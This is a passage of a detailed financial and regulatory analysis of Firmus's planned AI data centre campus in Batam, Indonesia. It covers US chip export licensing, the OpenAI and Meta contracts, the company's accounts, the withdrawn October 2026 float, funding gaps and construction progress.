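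A third bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote use. The House passed it in January 2026. BIS's November rule has since achieved part of the same aim, but a later administration could withdraw that rule more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

The November rule could also become stricter. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five, and senators of both parties want tighter enforcement. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records on how officials handled the Megaspeed investigation. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

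### What the rules mean for the Batam campus

The licence requirement is the same whether BIS treats Firmus as an Australian or a Singaporean company. Nvidia's support probably does not change this. The exemption is for American companies that receive the chips, and Firmus would still own and operate them even if Nvidia rented the computing capacity. Nvidia could perhaps buy the chips itself and have Firmus run them, but that would differ from the deal they announced.

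The most immediate problem is delay. In late November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to hold deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). One executive told the newspaper there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reported that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply.

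US agencies normally have 90 days to decide on a licence application or pass it to the president, but time spent waiting for information may not count. Even an application filed on the day the rule took effect might not get an answer until mid-February. Firmus could still open the campus in the first quarter of 2027, but a small first hall is more likely than rapid mass deliveries. The advance payments of up to US$550 million that Sean reported are due by December, so Firmus may have to pay for chips before anyone has permission to ship them.

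BIS has some reasons to approve the chips. Australia is a close American ally, and the Commerce Department wants other countries to adopt American technology. A licence with conditions on customers and inspections therefore seems more likely than a refusal. But BIS has just named Indonesia as a diversion risk, and the chips would go to one of the largest AI sites in the region.

DayOne's Chinese origins should matter less than who Firmus's customers are. DayOne is based in Singapore, and its former parent, GDS, holds a minority stake. DayOne would be the landlord and would not own the chips, so its history alone would not make the purchase Chinese. BIS could still ask who controls the building and who can enter the data halls. DayOne's business with ByteDance does not mean that ByteDance will use Firmus's chips.

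The customers are harder to assess because Firmus has not named most of them. It plans to rent to young AI companies, which often register in one country while their founders, staff and investors are in another. A start-up registered in Singapore counts as Chinese under the rule if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. BIS also expects data centre operators to examine any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

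Inference providers are an especially difficult case because a provider from California could rent hundreds of GPUs in Batam and use them to run models for a company in Shanghai. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so Firmus may also have to check its customers' customers. After the comment period, BIS could clarify how far this duty extends.

No known report links Firmus or the Batam campus to smuggling, or to Chinese customers that would need a licence. Firmus and Nvidia announced their agreement almost five months before the rule, so their June statements could not explain how they would comply with it. US law keeps licence applications confidential, so an exporter could have applied for one without the public knowing.

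The Indonesian government also has reason to care how Firmus checks its customers, because BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Indonesia was reviewing the rule's effects within days, while analysts warned of damage to investment, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). By 28 November its digital ministry was preparing three measures in response, according to Prayoga's *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026).

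## August to October 2026: customers, accounts and the failed share sale

### The August round

In August 2026 Firmus raised US$2 billion by selling new shares at a valuation of about US$10.5 billion. Information Age reported the amounts as A$2.85 billion and A$15 billion, and named Nvidia, the investment firm Blackstone and the trading firm Jane Street as backers. Funds led by Blackstone had agreed in February to lend to Firmus, so Blackstone became both a lender and a shareholder.

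At the August price, the company was worth US$8.5 billion before the new money, about 55 per cent more than in April. Firmus had announced the Batam campus in the meantime, so investors were probably paying partly for its plans there.

Firmus also increased its planned ASX float from US$2 billion in April to up to US$5 billion by mid-September, Dina reported. Firmus signed two well-known customers in September.

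### OpenAI, Meta and the capacity in Batam

The first was OpenAI. Under a multi-year agreement announced in early September, Firmus will provide it with dedicated computing capacity at two sites in Malaysia, according to w.media's *Firmus signs OpenAI as anchor while contracted capacity passes 900 MW* (2026). The companies did not disclose the price. OpenAI is less creditworthy than Meta or Microsoft, and must earn a satisfactory credit rating before Nvidia's guarantees for its Ohio site end. Lenders may therefore want more security for the Malaysian sites than they did for Melbourne.

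The agreement with Meta followed on 29 September. Firmus will provide Meta with GPU capacity at its "data centre facilities in Southeast Asia" for AI research and for developing and training models, with options to expand. Reuters' *Meta taps Australia’s Firmus for AI computing capacity in Southeast Asia* (2026) gives no site, size or price. Meta does not have to use the options, so the committed capacity may be much smaller than the maximum.

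Reuters also reported that Meta already uses GB300 systems at Firmus's Melbourne data centre. Meta is therefore almost certainly the customer that signed the March contract for about 18,400 chips, though Firmus would not name the customer at the time.

Neither OpenAI nor Meta has publicly tied its contract to Batam. OpenAI's capacity is in Malaysia. Meta's could be at any of Firmus's four Southeast Asian sites, which are one in Singapore, two in Malaysia and the Batam campus. The Singapore site has about four megawatts, too little for a large new contract. If OpenAI fills both Malaysian sites, Meta's capacity must be mostly in Batam. But OpenAI may not need all the Malaysian capacity, so Meta is a probable but unconfirmed customer for Batam.

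Unlike the young companies that Firmus had in mind as customers in June, Meta needs no credit support from Nvidia. If Meta signed a contract, Firmus could borrow against its promise to pay and might keep all the rent from the chips Meta used. Firmus's plans for Melbourne had changed in the same way.

Firmus's capacity figures suggest that it had another customer in mind for Batam before the Meta announcement. According to w.media, the OpenAI agreement took Firmus's contracted capacity "across all customers" past 900 megawatts. Sean puts everything that Firmus runs, builds or plans at about 911 megawatts, of which only about 550 megawatts are outside Batam. Firmus must therefore have been treating nearly all of Batam as contracted in early September.

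Firmus may already have included the Meta deal, three weeks before announcing it. Or it may have included Nvidia's probable promise to rent any capacity nobody else takes. The second explanation fits the June agreement better, because Firmus was already referring in June to "committed offtake agreements" for Batam. Both could be true, with Meta taking over capacity that Nvidia had agreed to rent.

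### The accounts to June 2026

Firmus had revenue of US$50.8 million and a loss of US$68.2 million in the year to 30 June 2026, according to Sean, whose investor newsletter draws on the audited accounts and press reports about them. Sean reports that the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, found only US$1,327 of Australian revenue in the accounts. If that figure is in thousands of dollars, as is common in company accounts, Australian revenue was about US$1.3 million, still less than 3 per cent of the total.

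The tiny Australian figure supports the view that Melbourne came online late. A hall of that size would have earned tens of millions of dollars by the end of June if it had been running since April as planned. Nearly all of Melbourne's revenue will therefore fall in the next financial year.

Almost all of the year's revenue must therefore have come from Asia, where Firmus had about four megawatts running, all in Singapore. That is about US$12.7 million per megawatt, in the middle of the US$11.6 million to US$13.9 million a year that Firmus's forecast implies for Batam. The comparison is encouraging but rough, because the four-megawatt figure is the difference between two rounded numbers and some of the revenue may have come from other services. Renting out a few thousand chips in Singapore is also easier than filling a campus ninety times as large.

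The accounts also include a commitment to buy US$8.3 billion of chips for Batam, about 160 times the year's revenue. Up to US$550 million of that is due in advance payments by December 2026, which is nearly eleven times the year's revenue but about a quarter of what Firmus raised in August. Whether Firmus could make these payments without the float depended on how much of the August money its other four projects had already used.

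In June, Firmus had spoken only of "up to" 170,000 accelerators, with no minimum. Companies normally list purchase commitments in their accounts only if a contract binds them, so a substantial part of the Batam order is probably binding. Cedar News' *Scrapped Firmus float casts doubt on billions in AI data centre builds* (2026), citing filings with the financial regulator, also refers to billions of dollars in chip commitments and says the failed float put them in doubt.

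### Does US$8.3 billion pay for all the chips?

US$8.3 billion for 170,000 chips is about US$49,000 per chip. If the 170,000 include CPUs and only about 113,000 are GPUs, the price is about US$73,000 per GPU. Neither price is unreasonable, so the price per chip is not enough to determine whether the commitment covers the whole campus.

Estimates of the total cost differ. At the US$38 million per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for two other DayOne sites, the Batam campus would cost about US$13.5 billion. Subtracting US$8.3 billion for chips would leave US$5.2 billion, or US$14 million per megawatt, for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. That is a reasonable amount, so on this estimate US$8.3 billion could buy all the computing hardware.

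Firmus's own budget is much higher. It planned to spend US$51 billion on five new data centres, according to Information Age. The five would add about 865 megawatts, an average of US$59 million per megawatt. At that rate, Batam's 360 megawatts would cost about US$21 billion. Chips and the equipment around them usually make up well over half the cost of an AI data centre. If they make up 60 to 75 per cent here, Batam's hardware would cost US$13 billion to US$16 billion, and the commitment would cover between half and two-thirds of it.

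The revenue forecast also suggests that the US$8.3 billion commitment covers only the first part of the hardware. Firmus expects US$25 billion to US$30 billion in revenue from Batam over six years. If all the hardware cost US$8.3 billion, at least two-thirds of that revenue would be left for electricity, rent, interest, Nvidia's share and profit. The model neocloud in the SemiAnalysis study kept less than 15 per cent of its revenue as profit before tax. High rents in 2026 might explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

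Most likely, Firmus has placed firm orders for about half of the hardware by value and can order the rest later. That would limit the damage if funding for the second half never came through.

No published budget divides the US$51 billion by site. The estimate of US$21 billion for Batam is based on its 42 per cent share of capacity. Its share of the cost could be lower, because DayOne is responsible for the buildings in Batam and Firmus may have to pay for more of the construction elsewhere. If its share of the cost were close to 42 per cent, Batam would be by far the largest project the float was meant to support.

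### Contracts of US$19.4 billion or US$72.8 billion

Firmus's directors wrote in the annual accounts that the company had US$19.4 billion of future contracts with big technology companies. The offer document for the float reportedly claimed US$72.8 billion, according to Sean.

| Sum | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US$8.3 billion | Chips for Batam | Purchase commitment in the accounts |
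| US$19.4 billion | Future contracts with big technology companies | Stated by the directors in the accounts |
| US$25–30 billion | Revenue from Batam in six years | Firmus's forecast from June |
| About US$30 billion | Borrowing for the new data centres | Planned |
| US$51 billion | Cost of five new data centres | Planned |
| US$72.8 billion | Contracts, according to the offer document | Reported, contents unclear |

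Spread over the whole 911-megawatt portfolio, the larger contract total of US$72.8 billion is about US$80 million per megawatt. That is within the Batam forecast of US$69 million to US$83 million per megawatt over six years, so the offer document probably counted all the capacity that Firmus described as contracted, at full price and for the full term.

At US$80 million per megawatt, the smaller total of US$19.4 billion would pay for about 240 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the portfolio. The directors counted only big technology companies, which would leave out start-ups in Batam and perhaps Nvidia's promise to rent unsold capacity. Adding the Batam forecast brings the total to between US$44 billion and US$49 billion. The remaining US$23 billion to US$28 billion could come from contracts signed after the directors wrote their letter, or from options that customers had not yet used.

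This reconciliation is only a guess about what the offer document contained. Whether or not it is right, the Batam forecast alone is larger than all the contracts in the accounts with big technology companies such as Meta, and some of those contracts must be for Melbourne. Even if all the rest were for Batam, they would have left more than US$5 billion of its expected revenue uncovered when the directors wrote their letter.

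Information Age gives a third version, in which Firmus claimed $20 billion in combined contract revenue once all its sites were running by 2028. This is almost certainly the US$19.4 billion rounded up. If the Batam forecast is right, revenue from all the sites would be higher, so the figure probably doesn't cover all of them.

Firmus "planned to issue" about US$30 billion of debt to build its data centres, according to AAP's *Hero to zero* (2026), so it did not yet owe the money. The only large loan it had announced was the February facility of up to US$10 billion, which was for Melbourne and other Australian sites (Milbank, 2026).

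Borrowing US$30 billion would have paid for 59 per cent of the US$51 billion programme, and the float and the August round would have brought in another US$7 billion. Even if the float had succeeded, Firmus would still have had to find the remaining US$14 billion from customers' payments, further share sales or the February loan, if that loan was not already part of the US$30 billion.

### A float at A$11 a share

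In a float, banks called lead managers offer a company's shares to large investors before the shares start trading on an exchange. During the bookbuild, each investor tells the banks how many shares it would buy and at what price. Firmus's four joint lead managers were Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and the Australian broker Morgans Financial.

The shares were priced at A$11 each around the beginning of October, within days of the Meta announcement. Firmus would have raised A$7.1 billion (US$5 billion) in what AAP called the second-largest float in Australian history. The sale would have valued the company at A$43.7 billion (US$30.6 billion), more than the supermarket chain Coles or the insurer QBE.

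The company planned to spend around $4.4 billion of the proceeds on buying and installing servers in Tasmania and Southeast Asia. Information Age does not give the currency, but the nearby sums are in US dollars, so this one probably is too. If Firmus had split the money in proportion to capacity, Batam would have received about US$1.8 billion, or 22 per cent of its US$8.3 billion chip commitment. Lenders typically finance 70 to 80 per cent of a neocloud's hardware, so the float would have covered about the share Firmus had to fund itself.

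The US$30.6 billion valuation was almost three times that of August. Without the US$5 billion of new money, it would have been US$25.6 billion, about 2.4 times as much as two months earlier. If all the shares on offer were new and Firmus had issued no others since August, the August investors had paid the equivalent of about A$4.50 a share, compared with the A$11 the banks were now asking.

### The end of the CDC partnership

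During the bookbuild, news broke that Firmus had lost its main partner in Australia. In October 2025 Firmus had announced an alliance with Nvidia and CDC to build A$73.3 billion of AI data centres across the country by 2028, with a target of 1.6 gigawatts. When Firmus raised another A$500 million that November, it told investors the money would help it reach that target, Capital Brief reported. The plan was an important reason Firmus's valuation tripled that autumn.

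On 6 October 2026, Greg Boorer, CDC's chief executive, revealed that CDC and Firmus had abandoned their partnership because they were "misaligned". Oliver Curtis, Firmus's joint chief executive, told Startup Daily that they had "mutually agreed earlier this year" not to go ahead, according to Information Age. Neither explained what the companies had disagreed about.

The direct effect on the float should have been small. Firmus still had its Melbourne hall in CDC's building, and none of the five new projects was on the Australian mainland. DayOne is the developer in Batam. Investors who read the list of sites closely could have seen that the 1.6-gigawatt plan had shrunk to about 911 megawatts, much of it now in Southeast Asia.

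The news did more harm to Firmus's credibility. By Curtis's own account, the company had known for some time that its best-known Australian plan would not go ahead, yet many people learned of it from the former partner in the week that the banks were collecting orders. Boorer had earlier defended Firmus's technology in The Age, so he was hard to dismiss as a hostile competitor. The lesson for Batam was that a partnership announced with Nvidia's name on it could end within a year.

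### Four days in October

By Wednesday night, after a poor response from investors, the banks were considering a cut to A$9. On Thursday, newspapers reported that they had tried a price of about A$8.25. The table shows the effect of each price if the number of shares had stayed the same.

| Share price | Value of the company | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| A$11 | A$43.7 billion | A$7.1 billion |
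| A$9 | A$35.8 billion | A$5.8 billion |
| A$8.25 | A$32.8 billion | A$5.3 billion |

Even A$8.25 was more than 80 per cent above the equivalent price that Nvidia, Blackstone and Jane Street had paid in August. Large investors refused to pay that much more two months later, which is a much milder judgement on Firmus than the word "failed" suggests.

Shares in Maas Group, an industrial company from Dubbo in New South Wales, fell more than 20 per cent to A$4.96 on Thursday 8 October. Maas owned 3.2 per cent of Firmus and was one of its suppliers, so it stood to lose both on its stake and on future orders. Firmus (2026) had said in September that its HyperCube systems were being made in regional New South Wales. Firmus withdrew the float on Friday 9 October, about two weeks before trading was due to start.

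### Why investors refused

Rob Talevski, chief executive of the online broker Webull Australia, gave AAP a simple explanation: "Clearly, demand's not there." He thought withdrawing the float would be a disaster "in a sense", but markets have short memories and Firmus could return later at a lower valuation. He also pointed to growing opposition to data centres, which might make them harder to build than investors had assumed. Both of Firmus's Tasmanian projects had met opposition, and Batam residents had blocked the entrance to another data centre park on 5 October, the day before Boorer's announcement.

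Critics also objected that Firmus had built so little. Only two of its seven sites were running, and Sean calculated that they had about 5 per cent of the total capacity. The float valued the company at about 600 times its annual revenue. That ratio overstates the problem because the accounts include almost no revenue from Melbourne, but even with a full year of it, investors would have been paying mainly for sites that did not exist yet.

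Before the float, Craig Scroggie, who runs the rival data centre company NextDC, had questioned whether Firmus could build facilities that were "fit for purpose" at the costs it projected. He compared them to a Bunnings Warehouse, one of an Australian chain of large hardware shops. According to Capital Brief's *NextDC’s Craig Scroggie throws shade at Firmus*, he was speaking to investors about NextDC's A$2.2 billion fundraising. He was competing with Firmus for the same money, so his opinion should be treated with some caution. But he raised a real issue, because Firmus's only large finished project was in a building that CDC provided. In Batam, Firmus again depends on an experienced developer, so Scroggie's criticism applies less there than to sites that Firmus builds itself.

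Anyone buying at A$11 also faced the risk that existing shareholders would sell heavily and push the price down. An investor from the September 2025 round had made more than ten times its money on paper by the time of the float, and Curtis's 13.3 per cent stake would have been worth roughly A$5 billion. Companies often make their largest shareholders agree not to sell for some months after a listing, but shareholders who remained free to sell would have had a strong reason to take their profit.

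These objections also applied in August, when Firmus sold US$2 billion of shares. Its sites were unbuilt then too, and the August investors had presumably studied its contracts. The price had since changed much more than the business, although the OpenAI and Meta agreements did strengthen the business somewhat. Boorer's announcement probably led reluctant investors to refuse, since talk of a price cut began the next day. At a price closer to August's, the float might well have gone ahead despite the announcement.

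### The case for the valuation

Firmus blamed the failed share sale on "recent market volatility and prevailing market conditions". Its board had decided that the available terms "would not appropriately reflect the strength of the Company's business", and it would look for private money instead. The board's objection to the terms implies that it could have sold shares but chose not to, which agrees with the reports of a price cut. Volatility may have made investors more cautious, but it does not explain why they objected to this price.

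Firmus protected existing shareholders from a larger dilution by refusing to sell shares at a lower price, but this put the building programme at some risk. It also meant Firmus might have to issue bonus shares, which some investors were entitled to if it had not floated by 30 November, according to Sean.

The banks had argued that A$11 was cheap. Morgan Stanley suggested that Firmus could be worth US$65 billion to US$90 billion, two to three times its value at the float price. Only future revenue could justify such a valuation, so it depends heavily on which contract total an investor believes. If customers paid the US$72.8 billion evenly over six years, Firmus would receive about US$12 billion a year, and the float would have valued its shares at 2.5 times annual revenue. If only the US$19.4 billion was certain, annual revenue would be US$3.2 billion and the multiple would be 9.5.

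Even the lower multiple makes the shares look like a better deal than they were, because Firmus planned to borrow about US$30 billion and would have to pay its lenders before its shareholders. The chips would also lose much of their value over the same six years, so much of the revenue would only recover their cost. An investor who accepted the US$72.8 billion figure could reasonably pay A$11, but also had to believe that five projects would open on time, that Firmus could borrow several times as much as it ever had, and that customers would use their options.

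The lead managers had a financial interest in completing the float, since that is how banks earn their fees. Firmus's underwriters and brokers had said that investor interest was "well in excess of the offer size", according to Information Age. That could have been true early on, when expressions of interest were not binding and the final price was unknown, but it was not true at A$11. By late October, Australia's corporate regulator was making early inquiries into whether the brokers had misrepresented the float or had conflicts of interest, according to AAP's *Corporate watchdog to probe failed $44b Firmus float* (2026). The regulator had not accused anyone of wrongdoing.

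## Since October 2026: the search for money and the state of the campus

### The private round

On the day it withdrew the float, Firmus was already asking existing investors for US$2 billion to US$3 billion, according to TMTPost's *据称Firmus在搁置IPO计划后寻求融资至多30亿美元*. The Chinese news item, dated 9 October, cites people familiar with the talks. Firmus had not settled the structure, which might combine shares and debt, and the sources did not say whether Nvidia would take part.

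Existing investors had planned to buy about half of the shares in the float, or roughly US$2.5 billion. That is the middle of the range Firmus was now seeking, so it was mostly asking them for money they had been ready to invest days earlier. But they had a reason to hesitate, because listed shares are easy to sell, while investors who buy privately may have to wait years to sell and usually want a lower price in return.

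If Firmus raised the whole US$2.5 billion by selling shares at its August valuation of US$10.5 billion, the buyers would own about 19 per cent of the company. At the valuation the banks had sought in October, they would own about 9 per cent. The founders' stake would therefore shrink much more at the lower valuation, but the campus needs the same amount of cash either way.

On 21 October The Information reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus. Even US$900 million would be less than half of the smallest round under discussion, so Firmus would still need other investors. That month, Dina reported, Jensen Huang described demand for neoclouds as "off the charts", which suggests that he was still inclined to support them.

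Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, before the deal had closed. According to The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint*, deals by Firmus and Nscale, a British neocloud, depended on Nvidia continuing to invest. On 15 November Sean still called cash for chips "the stuck step". Huang's return eight days later improved Firmus's chances, although he had reportedly begun cutting Nvidia's investments in such companies before he left.

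The mix of equity and debt matters because only equity can pay for the share of hardware costs that lenders will not finance. If Firmus raised US$2 billion, half of it as debt, it would have US$1 billion of new equity. If lenders covered three-quarters of the hardware cost, that equity would support US$4 billion of hardware, about half of the US$8.3 billion chip order for Batam. Firmus also has four other new data centres to equip.

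### Paying for chips before they earn rent

Firmus has to pay for most of the chips months before customers pay to use them. The timeline combines the reported dates with an assumption that each batch takes about three months to install and test.

| Step | Date | Effect on Firmus's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Advance payments for chips | By December 2026 | Pays up to US$550 million |
| First deliveries | First quarter of 2027 | Pays most of the remaining price of each batch |
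| Installation and testing | About three months for each batch | Pays staff, interest and probably rent to DayOne |
| First rent from customers | Second quarter of 2027 | Begins to receive money |
| Last deliveries | Early 2028, or later that year | Pays for the last batches while the earlier ones earn rent |

To see how large the gap could become, suppose the US$8.3 billion order arrives in twelve equal monthly batches from January 2027, and that Firmus pays for each batch on arrival and starts earning revenue from it three months later. If the order covers half of the campus's hardware, it should bring in about half of the forecast revenue, or roughly US$190 million a month once everything is running.

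By the time the first batch starts earning rent in April, Firmus has bought four batches for US$2.8 billion. By the end of December it has paid the full US$8.3 billion and collected about US$0.7 billion. That revenue also has to cover electricity, the building, interest and Nvidia's share. Advance payments open the gap between spending and revenue even earlier.

If lenders covered the usual 70 to 80 per cent of the Batam order, Firmus would have to find between US$1.7 billion and US$2.5 billion itself. The private round could pay for that, but only if nearly all of the round were equity and almost none of it went to the other projects.

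Borrowing the rest is difficult because each party waits for the others to commit. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* describes this problem for neoclouds in general. Lenders want a customer contract or a guarantee from a company with strong credit. Customers want to see enough equity to pay the deposits on the equipment, and shareholders want to see customers and lenders. Landlords want a customer and a loan before they rent out a building. The article adds that many neoclouds have built anyway.

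Firmus has already solved much of this problem in Batam. DayOne is developing the building, and Nvidia's promised support should satisfy lenders who doubt the customers. Firmus mainly lacks equity, which the float was supposed to provide. It probably also needs a new loan for Batam, since the February one was for Australia.

Nvidia's reported hold on deliveries to Indonesia gives Firmus more time to raise money, because the company should not have to pay the full price of a batch until it arrives. Firmus would still have to make the advance payments. At 10 per cent, interest on US$550 million is about US$4.6 million a month, or US$14 million over a three-month delay. Firmus could afford that, but it would also lose three months of rent.

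Sean wrote before the December deadline, so his account does not show whether Firmus made the advance payments. Firmus could have paid them from what remained of the US$2 billion it raised in August. Suppliers may also have agreed to wait, since Nvidia had put the deliveries on hold. Firmus's financial statements for the year to June 2027 should show whether it paid.

### The bonus shares

Some investors were entitled to bonus shares if Firmus had not floated by 30 November. Such terms compensate investors who thought they could sell their shares soon. The deadline may help explain why Firmus attempted such a large float in October, when most of its sites were unfinished.

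Firmus withdrew the float and was still looking for private money in mid-November, so it almost certainly missed the deadline. It would then owe the investors the shares unless they agreed to give up or postpone their claim. They might have agreed to that as part of the private round, since the same people were probably negotiating both.

Bonus shares would shift ownership from the other shareholders to those who receive them, without taking any cash from the campus. For example, if the August investors hold 19 per cent of Firmus and receive one free share for every ten they own, their stake would rise to about 20.5 per cent and everyone else's would fall from 81 to about 79.5 per cent. The actual terms could be more generous, and new investors would want to know them before agreeing on a price.

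### The state of the campus

Official counts of Batam's data centres give some idea of progress. At the end of September, BP Batam listed 16 projects, according to Widodo (2026) in *Investasi Data Center Terus Menggeliat*: two operating, five under construction, three preparing for construction and six in negotiation. On 5 November the local newspaper Batam Pos counted two finished data centres and eight under construction, which suggests that work had begun on the three in preparation.

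The DayOne site at Kabil, very probably the location of the Firmus campus, was almost certainly among the five already under construction in September. Fary Djemy Francis of BP Batam hoped for an opening there by the end of the year, which he would hardly have done if building had not begun. Baxtel also reported that the first data hall had reached a construction milestone by early October.

None of this shows how much of the 360 megawatts DayOne has built. A developer can finish one hall and start renting it out while the rest of the site is unbuilt. DayOne also needs a working connection to the grid, and its signed power contract does not prove that PLN Batam has finished the substation and cables.

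The authorities want data centres to use desalinated water, but it may arrive later than the electricity. On 2 November Batam Pos reported that construction of a desalination plant for data centres would begin soon. Large plants usually take more than a year to build, so a hall that opens in early 2027 would have to use dry coolers or draw on the island's ordinary water supply.

### The opening date

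The last known statements supporting an opening in the first quarter of 2027 came in September, when Dina repeated that date mid-month and Fary made his more optimistic remark on the 29th. BP Batam does not control Firmus's finances or chip deliveries, so Fary's hope is weak evidence about when customers will be able to use the campus.

Both statements came before Firmus withdrew its float and before the United States began requiring licences for chips sent to Indonesia. If a licence came in mid-February, the first chips arrived within two weeks and installation took three months, Firmus would receive its first rent around the end of May.

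A small, quick installation could still let Firmus announce an opening in March. But Firmus in Melbourne and DayOne at Nongsa were each up to about four months late. A similar delay in Batam would move the opening to June or July, even without a licence problem. First rent is therefore more likely between May and August 2027 than in the first quarter.

A full campus by early 2028, when The News International said deliveries would end, is much less likely. Firmus would need the money, the licence and the power to arrive in the right order for a whole year, and it has never completed a comparable project.

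### What happens if Firmus cannot pay

Firmus, DayOne and Nvidia have not published their contracts, so most of the consequences of a default can only be inferred. The table separates the known facts from the likely consequences.

| Asset | What is known | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Building | DayOne is developing it | DayOne finds another tenant |
| Power supply at Kabil | DayOne signed the contract with PLN Batam | DayOne keeps the power and offers it with the building |
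| Chips not yet delivered | Firmus's accounts include a US$8.3 billion commitment | Nvidia delays the order, reduces it or sells the chips elsewhere |
| Advance payments | Up to US$550 million is due by December | Firmus loses part of the money or uses it for a smaller order |
| Installed chips | Nvidia promises in similar agreements to rent unsold capacity | A lender takes control and keeps the chips running |

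DayOne could probably find another tenant to replace Firmus. Demand for AI computing is strong, and few sites near Singapore have a contract for 450 megawatts. An American company would be especially suitable because it can bring chips into Indonesia without a licence. Oracle already has a connection with DayOne in Batam, and Meta could rent a building there directly instead of renting chips from Firmus.

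A new tenant could also reuse much of the equipment. Firmus based its HyperCube design on Nvidia's blueprints, so the halls should suit other companies that install Nvidia racks. DayOne would still lose rent while it looked for a tenant and adapted the building. It would lose more if its power contract requires it to pay for unused capacity.

Nvidia should be able to sell undelivered chips easily, since its racks are standard products and short-term rents in late 2026 were far above the average that Firmus needs. It could also serve many of the same customers elsewhere. Nvidia describes its partners' new data centres as serving customers "across regions", and a start-up training a model does not usually need the computers to be in Batam.

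But Nvidia owns shares in Firmus and expects part of the rent, so it has good reasons to help the company before redirecting the chips. The Information took the October talks as a sign that Nvidia would keep backing neoclouds. Investing again, accepting a later payment date or agreeing to a smaller first order would each cost Nvidia less than the collapse of one of its first partners under the model.

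The effect of a default would depend heavily on its timing. Before delivery, Nvidia would still have the chips and could sell them to someone else. Once Firmus had installed them, a lender with a claim on them would want to keep them running in Batam, because they would earn no rent while being moved. Another company would have to operate them, and a new owner might need its own American licence. Nvidia's promise to rent unsold capacity would be valuable at that stage, but it would not help Firmus buy the chips.

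If Firmus runs short of money, it will most likely build a smaller campus and expand it more slowly. Firmus can install its HyperCubes one at a time, and it has probably placed firm orders for only about half of the hardware. If Nvidia invested US$500 million and lenders provided three-quarters of the cost, Firmus could buy US$2 billion of hardware, about a quarter of the order. That would be enough to open a large first phase and earn some rent before buying more.

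### Blackstone's US$16.5 billion plan

Another large data-centre investment in Batam became public in early December. Blackstone and several international partners plan to spend up to US$16.5 billion, according to *Investasi Data Center Rp275 T Bidik Batam* (Sultan, 2026). Investors reportedly set out the plan in a memorandum of understanding in Bali on 3 December. Such memorandums usually do not oblige anyone to spend money.

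That was the first day of the New Asia Forum, an investment conference in Bali founded with Danantara, the Indonesian state investment fund. LiveNews.co.nz's *New Asia Forum Closes Inaugural Edition with Investor Interest* (2026) carries the organisers' closing statement, which does not list the Batam plan among the main agreements. The statement refers to more than 30 memorandums and describes 22, so the Batam one could be among the rest. The omission is still surprising, because US$16.5 billion is more than three times the largest investment on the list.

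BP Batam had not heard officially about the plan either. Its deputy for public services, Ariastuty Sirait, said on 6 December that neither Danantara nor the investment ministry, both of which Rosan Roeslani heads, had informed the agency. BP Batam intended to follow up with the central government. As the island's own investment agency, it would normally know about a project that already had land, permits and power.

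The memorandum could, in principle, be a plan to finance the Firmus campus. Blackstone is a possible link, as both a lender to Firmus and a shareholder in it. The amount would also fit estimates of the campus's total cost, which range from about US$13.5 billion to US$21 billion.

Blackstone's project is more likely to be a separate one. Firmus had been looking for US$2 billion to US$3 billion since October and would have had good reason to announce a backer with US$16.5 billion. BP Batam also knew about the Firmus campus, which it had welcomed in June (Putut ATP, 2026, *BP Batam Sambut Investasi AI Firmus Technologies*). Blackstone does not need Firmus or DayOne to build in Batam, because it already controls AirTrunk, a large data centre operator in the Asia-Pacific region.

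The 275 trillion rupiah Blackstone plan could also include projects that BP Batam already knows under other names. It equals more than half of the roughly 500 trillion rupiah at which the agency valued its 16 data centre projects in September. Six of the 16 were still in negotiation, and Blackstone might be planning to finance some of them.

If the plan is new, it will compete with the Firmus campus for electricity. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's sites cost US$38 million per megawatt, including chips. At that rate, US$16.5 billion would pay for about 430 megawatts of IT power. If the money is only for buildings and their electrical and cooling equipment, it could pay for nearly 1,200 megawatts, which is about PLN Batam's target for the entire supply of Batam and Bintan at the end of 2027.

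DayOne has an advantage because it signed its power contract in April. A newcomer would probably have to wait for power stations that PLN Batam plans to add by 2034, or build its own. The power agreements in the forum's statement are for projects in Sulawesi and Java, so they will not add power to Batam's grid. Blackstone's plan is therefore a greater threat to any later expansion by Firmus than to the first halls.

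The forum's organisers promised to measure commitments against milestones at 30, 60 and 90 days. The 90-day milestone falls on 3 March 2027, so Danantara may have to name the partners and say where they intend to build before Firmus rents out its first chip in Batam.
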